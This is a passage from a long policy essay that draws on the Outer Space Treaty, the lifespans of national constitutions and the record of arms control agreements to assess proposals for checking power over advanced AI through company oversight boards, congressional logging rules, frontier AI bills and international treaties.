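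The superpowers could therefore sign without the intrusive inspections that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States could track launches and objects in orbit from its own stations. At the meeting of 8 October 1963, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, noted that relatively few objects would be in orbit, so a few hundred new ones would be a warning. Orbital bombs were no more useful in 1960 than in 1963, but by 1963 each side could watch the other and had reason to accept being watched, which probably explains the timing better than anything else.

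The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was a model for the Outer Space Treaty. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, had agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, with freedom of research and open inspection. They did not settle existing territorial claims, but they banned new ones. The American draft on visits to Moon bases came almost directly from this treaty. Space was easier in one respect, because seven countries already claimed parts of Antarctica and no country claimed the Moon. But having a model was not enough to secure agreement, since the Soviet Union did not accept Eisenhower's 1960 proposal to apply the Antarctic approach to space and agreed to something similar only six years later.

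Countries other than the superpowers influenced the treaty's wording more than its limits on weapons. Brazil got a promise that exploration would benefit all countries moved from the preamble into Article I. India called it "disastrous" that the American draft did not ban conventional weapons, but the superpowers would not accept such a ban. President William Tubman of Liberia wanted to pause space exploration for up to ten years so that people could think about how to use it, but no spacefaring country agreed.

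### What the treaty did not stop

The Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful test of its new fractional orbital bombardment system two days before it signed the treaty. The system used a rocket to put a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, avoiding the radars in Alaska and Greenland built to detect missiles coming over the North Pole.

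Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the system to the public in November 1967. He said it did not violate the treaty because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the test rockets carried no nuclear warheads. Some officials at the State Department and NASA disagreed. The White House decided not to accuse the Soviet Union, partly because it thought accusations it could not prove would damage the treaty.

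The tests stopped in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report attributed this to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which made it unnecessary to attack from an unexpected direction. The Soviet Union retired the system in 1983, after a later arms agreement had specifically banned it. The treaty's ban on orbital weapons therefore seems to have done little to stop the weapon that came closest to violating it.

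The treaty also permits conventional weapons in orbit. It bans weapons tests only on celestial bodies, although Johnson said when it entered into force that it prohibited them in space. Wheeler had told the Senate that the United States would need more reconnaissance and more research on anti-satellite weapons. Both superpowers developed such weapons without breaking the treaty's rules on weapons. Those rules also allowed the Soviet Union to fire a cannon from a space station in the 1970s and China to destroy one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, which left a cloud of debris.

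### The Moon Agreement of 1979

The treaty bars countries from owning any part of the Moon, but it does not mention mining and leaves open whether a company can extract lunar material and sell it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle this. It calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", and its parties promise to set up an international system to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. That system would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries.

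Only a few countries ratified the Moon Agreement, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined. American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against it because they thought it would prevent private investment.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 came before anyone could mine the Moon, but it still failed. By then it was fairly clear which countries would be able to mine first, and they would have had to share future profits with countries that could not get there. The 1967 treaty had placed equal limits on the superpowers, on things that neither of them much wanted. Timing alone therefore can't explain why the 1967 treaty succeeded and the Moon Agreement did not.

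### Space law under strain

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is now under more pressure than at any time since the 1960s. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. In April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and call on countries not to develop such weapons. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, saying that it should have covered all weapons in space.

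Article IV bans countries from placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not from developing one on the ground, so Russia could get very close to having this weapon without breaking the treaty. The ban was easy to keep in 1967, when a bomb in orbit was a poor way to attack a city and so nearly useless. It may be harder to keep now, because a nuclear explosion in space could disable many of the roughly 15,000 satellites at once. Most of the active ones are operated from the United States.

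National laws are filling the gap on mining. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar one in 2017. Supporters of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Some governments and lawyers think the laws conflict with Article II. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies, including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. Sandler notes that lawyers have cited such deals as evidence that a new rule is forming through practice.

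The United States also launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, a set of voluntary principles for exploring the Moon. They had 59 signatories by December 2025, not including China or Russia. The accords treat mining as compatible with the ban on appropriation and provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate before they enter. A safety zone is not a territorial claim, but it could give the first country to reach a good site much of the benefit of owning it. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, worry that early arrivals will take the best places and leave later ones to work around them.

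The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan call the treaty a weak instrument that depends on goodwill. Yet they think it is the best option available, and they would build on it by recognising space in law as an environment that needs protection. India, Brazil, Chad and Sierra Leone were among the subcommittee's 28 members, although they got little of what they wanted on weapons. Barentine and Venkatesan therefore go too far when they say that the negotiators completely shut out developing countries.

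Sandler thinks a new treaty or a major amendment is unrealistic because more than 110 countries with conflicting priorities would have to agree. He proposes a regular conference of the parties, like the annual climate conferences. Its members could agree on what terms such as "appropriation" mean without US Senate approval, because they would be interpreting the treaty, not amending it. The Antarctic Treaty has grown through regular meetings and additional agreements in a way the Outer Space Treaty has not. But a conference would still need the United States, China and Russia to agree, and a government could probably abandon an interpretation more easily than a treaty its legislature had ratified.

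The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* (2026) argues that powerful countries left the terms open to protect their future freedom of action. The record of 1966 supports this only in part. Rusk and Gromyko did protect their own programmes, but Dembling's account suggests many details are missing because the subcommittee was in a hurry and expected to deal with them later. Four more treaties followed by 1979, but the major space powers joined only the first three, on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering spacecraft.

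*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicted major new space agreements by around 2027. If that means a binding treaty, the prediction now looks unlikely to come true. In a February 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, Sandler said that the era of treaty-making was "definitely over" and that the chance of even a space conference within a year was "vanishingly slim". A UN working group is due to recommend principles on space resources in 2027, but these would be voluntary. The prediction could still come true if a voluntary agreement with wide support counts as major. Negotiators needed only seven months in 1966 because the two governments that mattered most had already accepted most of the text, and the United States, China and Russia have no such text today.

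## What counts across many constitutions and arms agreements show

### Why four famous cases can mislead

People still study the United States Constitution because it lasted, and the Baruch Plan because an arms race followed its failure, but both are unusual. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), the American constitution is the oldest national constitution still in force, and only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years by 2014.

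Suppose a hundred countries wrote strict limits on their rulers just after a revolution, and ninety of these constitutions collapsed within five years. A historian who studied only the ten that survived would notice that all were written early, and might conclude that acting early works. To test that conclusion, the historian would also need to study the ninety that failed and the countries that waited.

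Large datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it. A government that considers limiting its own power and quietly drops the idea leaves nothing to count. Most datasets of constitutions include only adopted ones, and most lists of arms agreements leave out talks that ended without a signed agreement.

### How long drafting takes

Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, drew 150 constitutions at random from a list of 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, and found start and end dates for 148. Making a constitution took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 months. The standard deviation was 22 months because a few countries took many years.

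Myanmar's military government spent 17 years on the constitution it adopted in 2008. In Romania, a new cabinet announced on 12 February 1938 that it would have a constitution drafted. The king put it into effect 15 days later, after a referendum in which people voted aloud under a state of siege.

The American, West German and Japanese constitutions took a fairly typical amount of time to complete. The American one took about 13 months from the opening of the Philadelphia convention to the ninth state's ratification. The West German one took about eight months from the first meeting of the Parliamentary Council. The Japanese one also took about eight months, even though Americans wrote its first draft in little more than a week.

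These figures measure how long drafting took, which can be shorter than the opportunity to write a constitution. Ginsburg and colleagues usually counted from when a government announced that it would write a constitution, or from when the drafters were elected or first met, until the constitution was promulgated (formally put into effect). The opportunity may exist long before the announcement and continue after the drafters have finished. The drafting time of a successful constitution is therefore closer to a minimum for how long its opportunity lasted. The sample also leaves out drafters who ran out of time.

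We can't tell from the data whether the median is ten months because most opportunities close after about a year, or because people need ten months to write a constitution even when the opportunity lasts a decade.

A constitution can also be written quickly because nobody is in a position to object. Napoleon had a new one a little more than a month after his coup of November 1799. Ginsburg and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that both the fastest and the slowest processes tend to occur outside democracies. The public has no time to organise during a very fast process and stops paying attention during a very slow one. Drafting can also be used to remove limits on power, as in Romania's constitution of 1938, which set up a royal dictatorship.

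### Whether it takes a crisis

Elster thinks new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, and he lists eight kinds of trigger, including economic trouble, revolution, defeat in war and independence from a colonial power. His evidence comes from Europe and North America because he did not feel he knew enough about other regions.

The larger count shows a weaker link between upheaval and new constitutions. Ginsburg and colleagues report that about half of new constitutions came within three years of a military conflict, an economic or domestic crisis, a coup, or a change of regime or territory. In the 1970s, Sweden replaced a constitution more than 160 years old after nearly two decades of preparation and without any emergency. The Soviet Union (1936 and 1977) and China (1982) adopted new constitutions after new leaders had taken over.

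Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a crisis. Horowitz, in *Constitution-Making*, agrees with Elster, but he counts any time when people have come to see the existing arrangements as illegitimate or ineffective. That definition covers the United States after 1786, but it would also cover most other cases, since people rarely replace a constitution they are happy with.

The figure of one half is also hard to interpret without knowing how often countries in similar trouble kept their constitutions. In a country that has a coup or a financial crash every few years, almost any event will fall within three years of one. Still, the count shows that reformers can sometimes act without waiting for a disaster.

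A constitution is meant to last indefinitely, so people should write it calmly and look beyond their own interests. Elster's paradox is that they usually write one in a crisis, which encourages passion and threats. In July 1789, for example, the French assembly debated while royal troops gathered near Versailles and angry crowds gathered in Paris.

Elster suggests several ways to improve the conditions for writing a constitution. The assembly should meet away from large cities and soldiers, and it should have a deadline so that no group can get its way by stalling. The constitution should also take effect some time after it is adopted. This delay would restore some of the veil of uncertainty, because the drafters would know less about who would hold office under the new rules. But Elster admits that a country in crisis can rarely wait that long.

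Norway's amendment procedure has a similar delay. Members of one parliament propose a change, and only the next elected parliament can vote on it, so the proposers cannot be sure who will benefit.

A crisis also affects what drafters fear. Horowitz describes constitutions as plans for the future made by people looking backward. Iraq was highly centralised until 2003, and its 2005 constitution created one of the most decentralised federations in the world. Looking backward helps little against a kind of power that nobody has held before.

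### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report that constitutions have lasted only 17 years on average since 1789. They treat ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat to a constitution, and find that wars and other crises make its collapse more likely.

Descriptions of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) disagree about the median lifespan of constitutions. One gives nineteen years and the publisher's page gives nine, both less than a generation.

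These averages give a lot of weight to unstable countries because each new constitution is counted separately. Haiti and the Dominican Republic have both replaced their constitutions many times, so they add many short lifespans to the data, while the United States adds one long one. One reviewer suspects in the blog post *Book Review* that the average would be longer without those two countries.

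Elkins and colleagues find that three features help a constitution survive:

- **Inclusion.** More people take part in adopting it, so more people have a reason to defend it.
- **Flexibility.** People can amend it without too much difficulty, so they don't have to replace it when circumstances change.
- **Specificity.** It sets out the bargain in detail, which leaves less to argue about later.

The American constitution is a poor model on all three counts. Ginsburg and Melton, quoted in The Local, say a small group ignored its instructions and adopted a text that is short on detail and extremely hard to change. They credit the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution mainly to how easy it is to amend. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper, but the larger dataset supports the same conclusion.

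The evidence on inclusion is mixed. Ginsburg and colleagues report that, at least in democracies, constitutions last longer if voters approved them in a referendum or elected the assembly that adopted them. But Thailand's 1997 constitution, which followed wide public consultation, ended in a coup nine years later with little protest. In Uganda, people who had taken part in making the constitution were no more likely to support it than people who had not.

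The finding about flexibility complicates attempts to fix limits on power in advance. A constitution that is easy to amend may survive because governments can remove provisions that constrain them, but one that is very hard to amend protects its limits only until people replace the whole constitution, as the Americans did with the Articles of Confederation. The Basic Law is a compromise between the two, with a small core that cannot be amended.

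A constitution's lifespan is therefore a rough measure of how well its checks work. Horowitz adds that a good rule can disappear along with a bad constitution. Lebanon's political settlement of 1943 collapsed in civil war in the 1970s, and many people concluded that all of its institutions had failed. The rule fixing the ratio of Christians to Muslims in public posts at six to five clearly had, because it was based on a 1932 census and could not adjust as the Muslim share of the population grew. But the electoral system had encouraged politicians to seek votes across religious lines, and the Lebanese brought it back in much the same form after the war.

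### Constitutions written under occupation

West Germany and Japan adopted lasting limits on power under foreign occupation, but most occupation constitutions have been short-lived. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* identifies 42 constitutions that countries adopted during or shortly after an occupation since 1816. Their life expectancy was about 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions. Most were gone before the occupation ended or very soon afterwards. Of the few that outlasted it, half were replaced within two years.

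The occupation itself may not cause the difference in lifespan. Ginsburg and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in a later analysis that controlled for other factors. Countries under occupation have often just lost a war, which would put any constitution at risk.

Elkins and colleagues argue that these constitutions tend to be weak because an outsider enforces them. Local politicians have less reason to compromise while a foreign army is there to settle disputes, and citizens do not get used to resisting abuses themselves. Cuba's 1902 constitution gave the United States a right to intervene if Cuban institutions failed. Rival Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to step in on its side.

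Japan avoided this because each main political camp had something to lose. The left wanted to keep Article 9, and the right wanted to keep the emperor. The Socialists usually had enough seats to block an amendment but never enough to pass one, so reopening the constitution might have left both sides worse off. In this account, the constitution became self-enforcing after the Americans left.

It was also less foreign than its origins suggest. Elkins and colleagues compared the topics it covers with those in 63 constitutions in force in or before 1946. The closest match was Japan's own Meiji Constitution, and the American one came sixth. But a familiar text does not guarantee success. The list of rights in Iraq's 2005 constitution had almost nothing in common with the American one, yet the constitution did not stop the country's slide into violence.

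### Drafters who write rules for themselves

If people limit power more willingly before they hold it, constitutions written by those already in office should contain weaker limits. Elster recommends that special assemblies write constitutions and then disband, because he expects a sitting legislature to give itself too much power.

Ginsburg and colleagues tested this with an index of 21 powers that a constitution might give the legislature. A constitution that grants all of them scores 1.

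| Who led the process | Constitutions | Average legislative power |
|---|---|---|
| Special assembly | 103 | 0.38 |
| Special assembly that became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 |

Legislatures that wrote constitutions did not give themselves more power than special assemblies gave legislatures. Constitutions did give legislatures less power when presidents, kings or juntas led the process. That difference remained after Ginsburg and colleagues allowed for change over time, but it was only about one and a half of the 21 powers. Countries with strong executives may also be more likely both to let the executive lead the process and to accept a weak legislature. And members of a special assembly may hope to sit in the next parliament, so they are not necessarily disinterested.

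People who hold power sometimes give up an advantage, but it would be unwise to count on it. Elster's *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* gives examples of both outcomes. After Napoleon's defeat in 1814, his senators drafted a constitution that gave them extravagant privileges, and public anger allowed the new king to reject it. More recently, Iceland's parliament rejected a draft constitution that would have ended the heavy overrepresentation of rural districts. By contrast, Germany's Social Democrats gave women the vote in 1919 although they expected to lose seats as a result, and in 1990 Václav Havel chose an electoral system that let his former Communist enemies into Czechoslovakia's constituent assembly.

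Measures like the 21-point index describe what constitutions say, not whether governments obey them. In a 2020 book, the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared constitutional rights with governments' conduct around the world. They found little sign that adding a right to free speech or a ban on torture made governments behave better. Rights to form political parties, unions and religious groups did seem to help, probably because they protect organisations that can fight back.

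Presidential term limits are a more direct test, since they require a president to give up power on a known date. Versteeg and other colleagues found that about a third of the presidents who reached their term limits after 2000 tried to stay, generally by amending or reinterpreting the constitution rather than openly ignoring it. Wide public resistance usually stopped those who failed, and courts were less of an obstacle.

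This fits the theory of enforcement that Elkins and colleagues use. Nobody outside a country can make its rulers keep to the constitution, and a citizen who resists alone takes a great risk for little effect. People are more likely to act together if they can all recognise a violation. They can easily tell when a president has stayed past a two-term limit, but they will argue about whether a president has abused emergency powers.

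### Which limits on weapons have held

Clear rules also do better between countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They compiled attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present and judged whether each had restrained what governments did. Their summary has 44 entries, and the outcomes break down roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Entries | Examples |
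|---|---|---|
| Successful or generally successful | 24 | Expanding bullets, biological weapons, blinding lasers |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Size of navies between the wars, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Poison gas in 1899, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

More than half of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded, but this share overstates the chance of success. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments compete over most weapons without trying to limit them. The list also leaves out many failed negotiations, including the Baruch Plan and the 1932 conference at which 31 countries failed to agree on the size of their armies.

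The judgments can also be generous. Scharre and Lamberth rate the ban on biological weapons as generally successful, although the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, secretly violated it with a huge programme.

Some of the successes have not lasted. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks the nuclear arms control system that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, reached its expiry date in February 2026. The treaty "might be dead", according to the title of a March 2026 policy brief cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack.

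Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value matters most in whether governments give it up. Governments have mostly given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful.

Complete bans have also done better than rules about how to use a weapon. Countries agreed in 1980 to keep landmines away from civilians, but by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The complete ban of 1997 worked much better, at least among the countries that joined. Between the world wars, governments repeatedly agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before attacking them. But submarines had to surface to give a warning, which made them easy to ram or shell, and all sides eventually abandoned the rule in the Second World War.

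Complicated limits have sometimes worked between two countries in peacetime, as with the American and Soviet missile treaties. Several of these treaties broke down when countries outside them became a concern. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China.

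Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference, while fear of retaliation mattered much more. Germany murdered vast numbers of people with poison gas during the Second World War but did not use it against armies that could have retaliated with gas. A power with no rival able to retaliate would lack this reason for restraint.

Countries also need a way to see what others are doing, but they have little experience with formal inspection outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two major non-nuclear ones since 1945, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe, and the agreement on conventional forces has collapsed.

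### Bans made before deployment

Scharre and Lamberth think new technology makes arms control easier in some ways and harder in others, and their cases support this. A government gives up less by banning a weapon it doesn't yet have, because its armed forces don't depend on the weapon and no part of the bureaucracy exists to defend it. But nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, and people may not appreciate how terrible it is until someone uses it.

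In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned three new weapons: projectiles that spread poison gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets held. The ban on gas covered projectiles but not canisters, and Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. The delegates also failed to foresee how hard it would be to defend cities against aircraft. They correctly identified which weapons would cause trouble but misjudged how the technology would develop.

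Later bans on new weapons have a better record. Nobody has put nuclear weapons on the seabed, which a 1971 treaty forbids, or built weapons designed to leave fragments that X-rays can't detect, which governments banned in 1980. This is probably because hardly anyone wanted to. Undetectable fragments, for example, make wounds worse but are no better at stopping soldiers.

Blinding lasers are a better test because they would have been useful and many armed forces could have built them. Governments banned them in 1995, before any army had fielded them widely, and the ban has held. But it is very narrow, covering only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies can still get much of the same effect. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban should describe what a weapon is intended to do, because its technical details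 are likely to change.

Bans made after a weapon has been used can work too. After gas had injured huge numbers of soldiers, governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons, and armies mostly refrained from using them on the battlefield in the Second World War. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions came after decades of civilian deaths. These examples make it hard to argue that a weapon can't be limited once armies have it.

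Early agreements may still help by making later ones easier. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on a very old taboo against poison, and the landmine treaty probably helped campaigners win the ban on cluster munitions eleven years later.

### Powerful weapons without a substitute

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reviewed arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

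The ban on biological weapons is a weak counterexample. Major powers signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union, but germs could spread to the attacker's own side, and these powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought that biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also helped the major powers keep their lead, because biological weapons offered poorer countries a cheaper means of mass destruction. Governments signed even though the ban had no inspections, because a violation would not have put their survival at risk.

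Blinding lasers also fit the pattern, since an army that gives them up can still dazzle or shoot enemy soldiers. The treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, and for most of that time the defences did not work well enough to change the balance between the superpowers. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look practical.

The naval treaty of 1922 is perhaps the hardest case for them. Five leading naval powers limited the number and size of their battleships, the most powerful weapons of the day. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American and British tonnage. But the treaty capped an existing weapon and did not stop anyone from developing new ones. It left smaller ships unlimited at first, and it ended after 14 years because Japan would no longer accept its share.

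This finding warrants some caution. Very few technologies have been both new and decisive, so there have been few chances for an exception. It is also easy to point to a substitute in hindsight for any weapon that governments gave up. The finding concerns limits that major powers accept for themselves, and they have been much more successful at stopping other countries from getting a weapon. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while many people in the 1960s expected 25 to 30.

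Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless think that limits backed by verification might be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, because the leading country has more to lose from equal rules. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the historical record. Most of the weapons that governments successfully banned in advance were ones they could easily do without, so it is impossible to tell how much the timing helped. A proper test would require a case where rivals agreed early to give up something both expected to be decisive, and none of the treaties Emery-Xu and colleagues examined fits that description.

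## AI proposals that draw on these precedents

By December 2026, people worried about who would control advanced AI had proposed contracts to bind companies, laws to bind companies and governments, and treaties to bind rival countries. Several of these proposals borrow openly from the historical cases, including the case that failed.

### Binding a company

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Andrew Hall objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its model Claude, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Under the constitution, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but Anthropic could retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical. Hall makes the same objection to OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles, though he thinks OpenAI was probably wise not to call its document a constitution.

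As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal discussions. The board could delay any deployment for 90 days pending an independent review, and employees could trigger the same delay by petition. Hall wants employees to have this power because engineers sometimes see dangers their managers ignore, as happened before the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

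Anthropic's directors could block the board by not signing the contract. Once they signed, a court could presumably enforce it like any other contract. Hall's main condition is that Anthropic must not be able to fire the enforcer or change the terms alone. He relies on the English settlement of 1688 and on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Hall has helped Meta design this kind of oversight, so he knows the model well but has a stake in it. The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but its advice on general policy isn't binding.

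A 90-day delay would hurt a company that needs to sell its model. But a company that wanted to dominate everyone else might keep its best model secret and use it for AI research or hacking, and it is unclear whether Hall's board could delay that use. An AI company that needs investors and customers is in much the same position as the English king who needed lenders, but it might not always need them.

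A company that accepts limits alone also risks losing to rivals that don't. Hall suggests that Anthropic promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done the same. The American states similarly agreed in 1787 that the Constitution would bind no state until nine had ratified it. But Hall's version requires both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree, so either could block it, as Rhode Island blocked the import duty in the 1780s.

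Anthropic already has part of what Hall asks for. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Hall treats the trust as an internal body. He notes that Anthropic still selected the board in early 2026, although the plan was for the trust eventually to choose a majority. The trust's powers are entrenched, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's announcement of the trust.

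Anthropic also says in *Claude's Constitution* that it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it wants to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of Hall's diagnosis, writing in a passage Hall quotes that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies. Amodei puts more weight on legislation, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Hall answers that a company can give up some control without waiting for the government.

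### Binding a government

The American government can easily undo some of its own limits on AI. As Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.

Governments will use powerful AI in areas that they alone control, such as war, intelligence and policing. The companies that supply it often can't see how it is used, because many contracts forbid them to keep any data, and legislators rarely have access to secret programmes. As AI replaces officials and soldiers, fewer people will be left to refuse an unlawful order. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something much worse.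 Making AI obedient doesn't solve this problem, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey the leader of a coup.

Forethought wants Congress to make agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and national security staff could report abuses to Congress more freely. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much force any one person can command, or requiring several people to authorise an operation. Outsiders could use these rules to find an abuse and end it, so they are checks in the strict sense. But the president could veto them, and agencies could try to avoid them by classifying their work.

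Forethought's historical examples are American laws. The McMahon Act of 1946, which scientists who had worked on the bomb supported, put civilians in charge of atomic energy. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 followed a Senate inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies and required the government to get warrants from a special court. Congress passed both laws after the power had arrived, the first a year after Hiroshima and the second after decades of spying on Americans.

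Congress has rewritten the McMahon Act, but a civilian department still builds American nuclear warheads. The surveillance law failed after the attacks of September 2001, when the government wiretapped people without the court's warrants for about four years before a newspaper revealed it. An ordinary law can last for generations, but in a secret field it works only if someone outside the agency can see violations. This is a good reason to start with logs and whistleblowers.

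Advocates can pursue these rules without waiting for a founding moment. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and legislators can attach other measures to it. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the act for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A president who wants the army funded has to go back to Congress the following year, which is roughly how the English Parliament kept its power over the Crown. Forethought expects more oversight when Congress and the presidency belong to different parties. West Germany's opposition got its controls on the army in the same way in 1956, when the government needed its votes.

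Forethought also wants someone to write a plan now for any future government-run AI project. Officials would probably set up such a project in a crisis and use whatever plan already existed. A good plan would divide control among several bodies, require outside audits and include an expiry date.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

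| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Party support | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat | Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Distinctive feature | Can limit the pace of AI development | Developers need approval before any release | No binding federal safety standards |

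The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, closing the gap in Hall's proposal. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That matters for the argument about timing because automated research is the most widely discussed way for one company to get far ahead of the others.

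Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after the president signed it, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Elster recommended this kind of delay for constitutions, but it is riskier with AI because one company could become dominant before the rules applied to it. Even so, to escape the rules, that company would have to get a law repealed, which is harder than stopping a bill.

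In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the bill would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", which is close to the distinction between a check and a promise. Of the four cases, the bill most resembles Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space.

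None of the three bills would be entrenched. A later Congress could repeal any of them with a majority in each house and the president's signature. In practice repeal would be somewhat harder, because most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can usually block a bill. But the 60-vote requirement is a Senate rule, and a simple majority of senators could abolish it.

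A government could also weaken these laws without repealing them. Congress could cut the regulator's budget, and the president could appoint a commerce secretary who never blocked a model. State laws such as California's would still give some protection, but a later Congress could override them with an ordinary law. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent all this, but Forethought would rather solve these problems without one because amendments are so hard to pass.

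The bills also do little about the danger that worries Forethought most. They would let the executive branch check companies, but outside oversight of the executive branch itself is not their main purpose.

### Three models for a treaty

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, who once ran public policy at DeepMind, presents the Outer Space Treaty as a hopeful precedent for AI. American presidents treated space as a contest with the Soviet Union and still negotiated limits on it. Harding takes this as evidence that political leaders can choose to restrain a new technology even while competing over it.

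An AI treaty modeled on the Outer Space Treaty would state general principles, ban a few military uses and make each government responsible for its own companies. Either the United States or China could defeat it by staying out. With no enforcer, it would depend on each country's ability to monitor the other and on how little each wanted what it had given up. The superpowers agreed easily in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit because neither had much use for them there. Governments might similarly agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, since hardly anyone wants that. The precedent offers much less support for a treaty that limits how capable AI may become.

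The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, led by the activist Rufo Guerreschi, is far more ambitious. It wants international bodies to control the most dangerous AI, as Baruch's authority would have controlled dangerous atomic activity. It proposes that governments write the treaty in a constituent assembly, like the Philadelphia convention of 1787, so that one country's veto cannot block the talks. It has also urged Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to take the lead.

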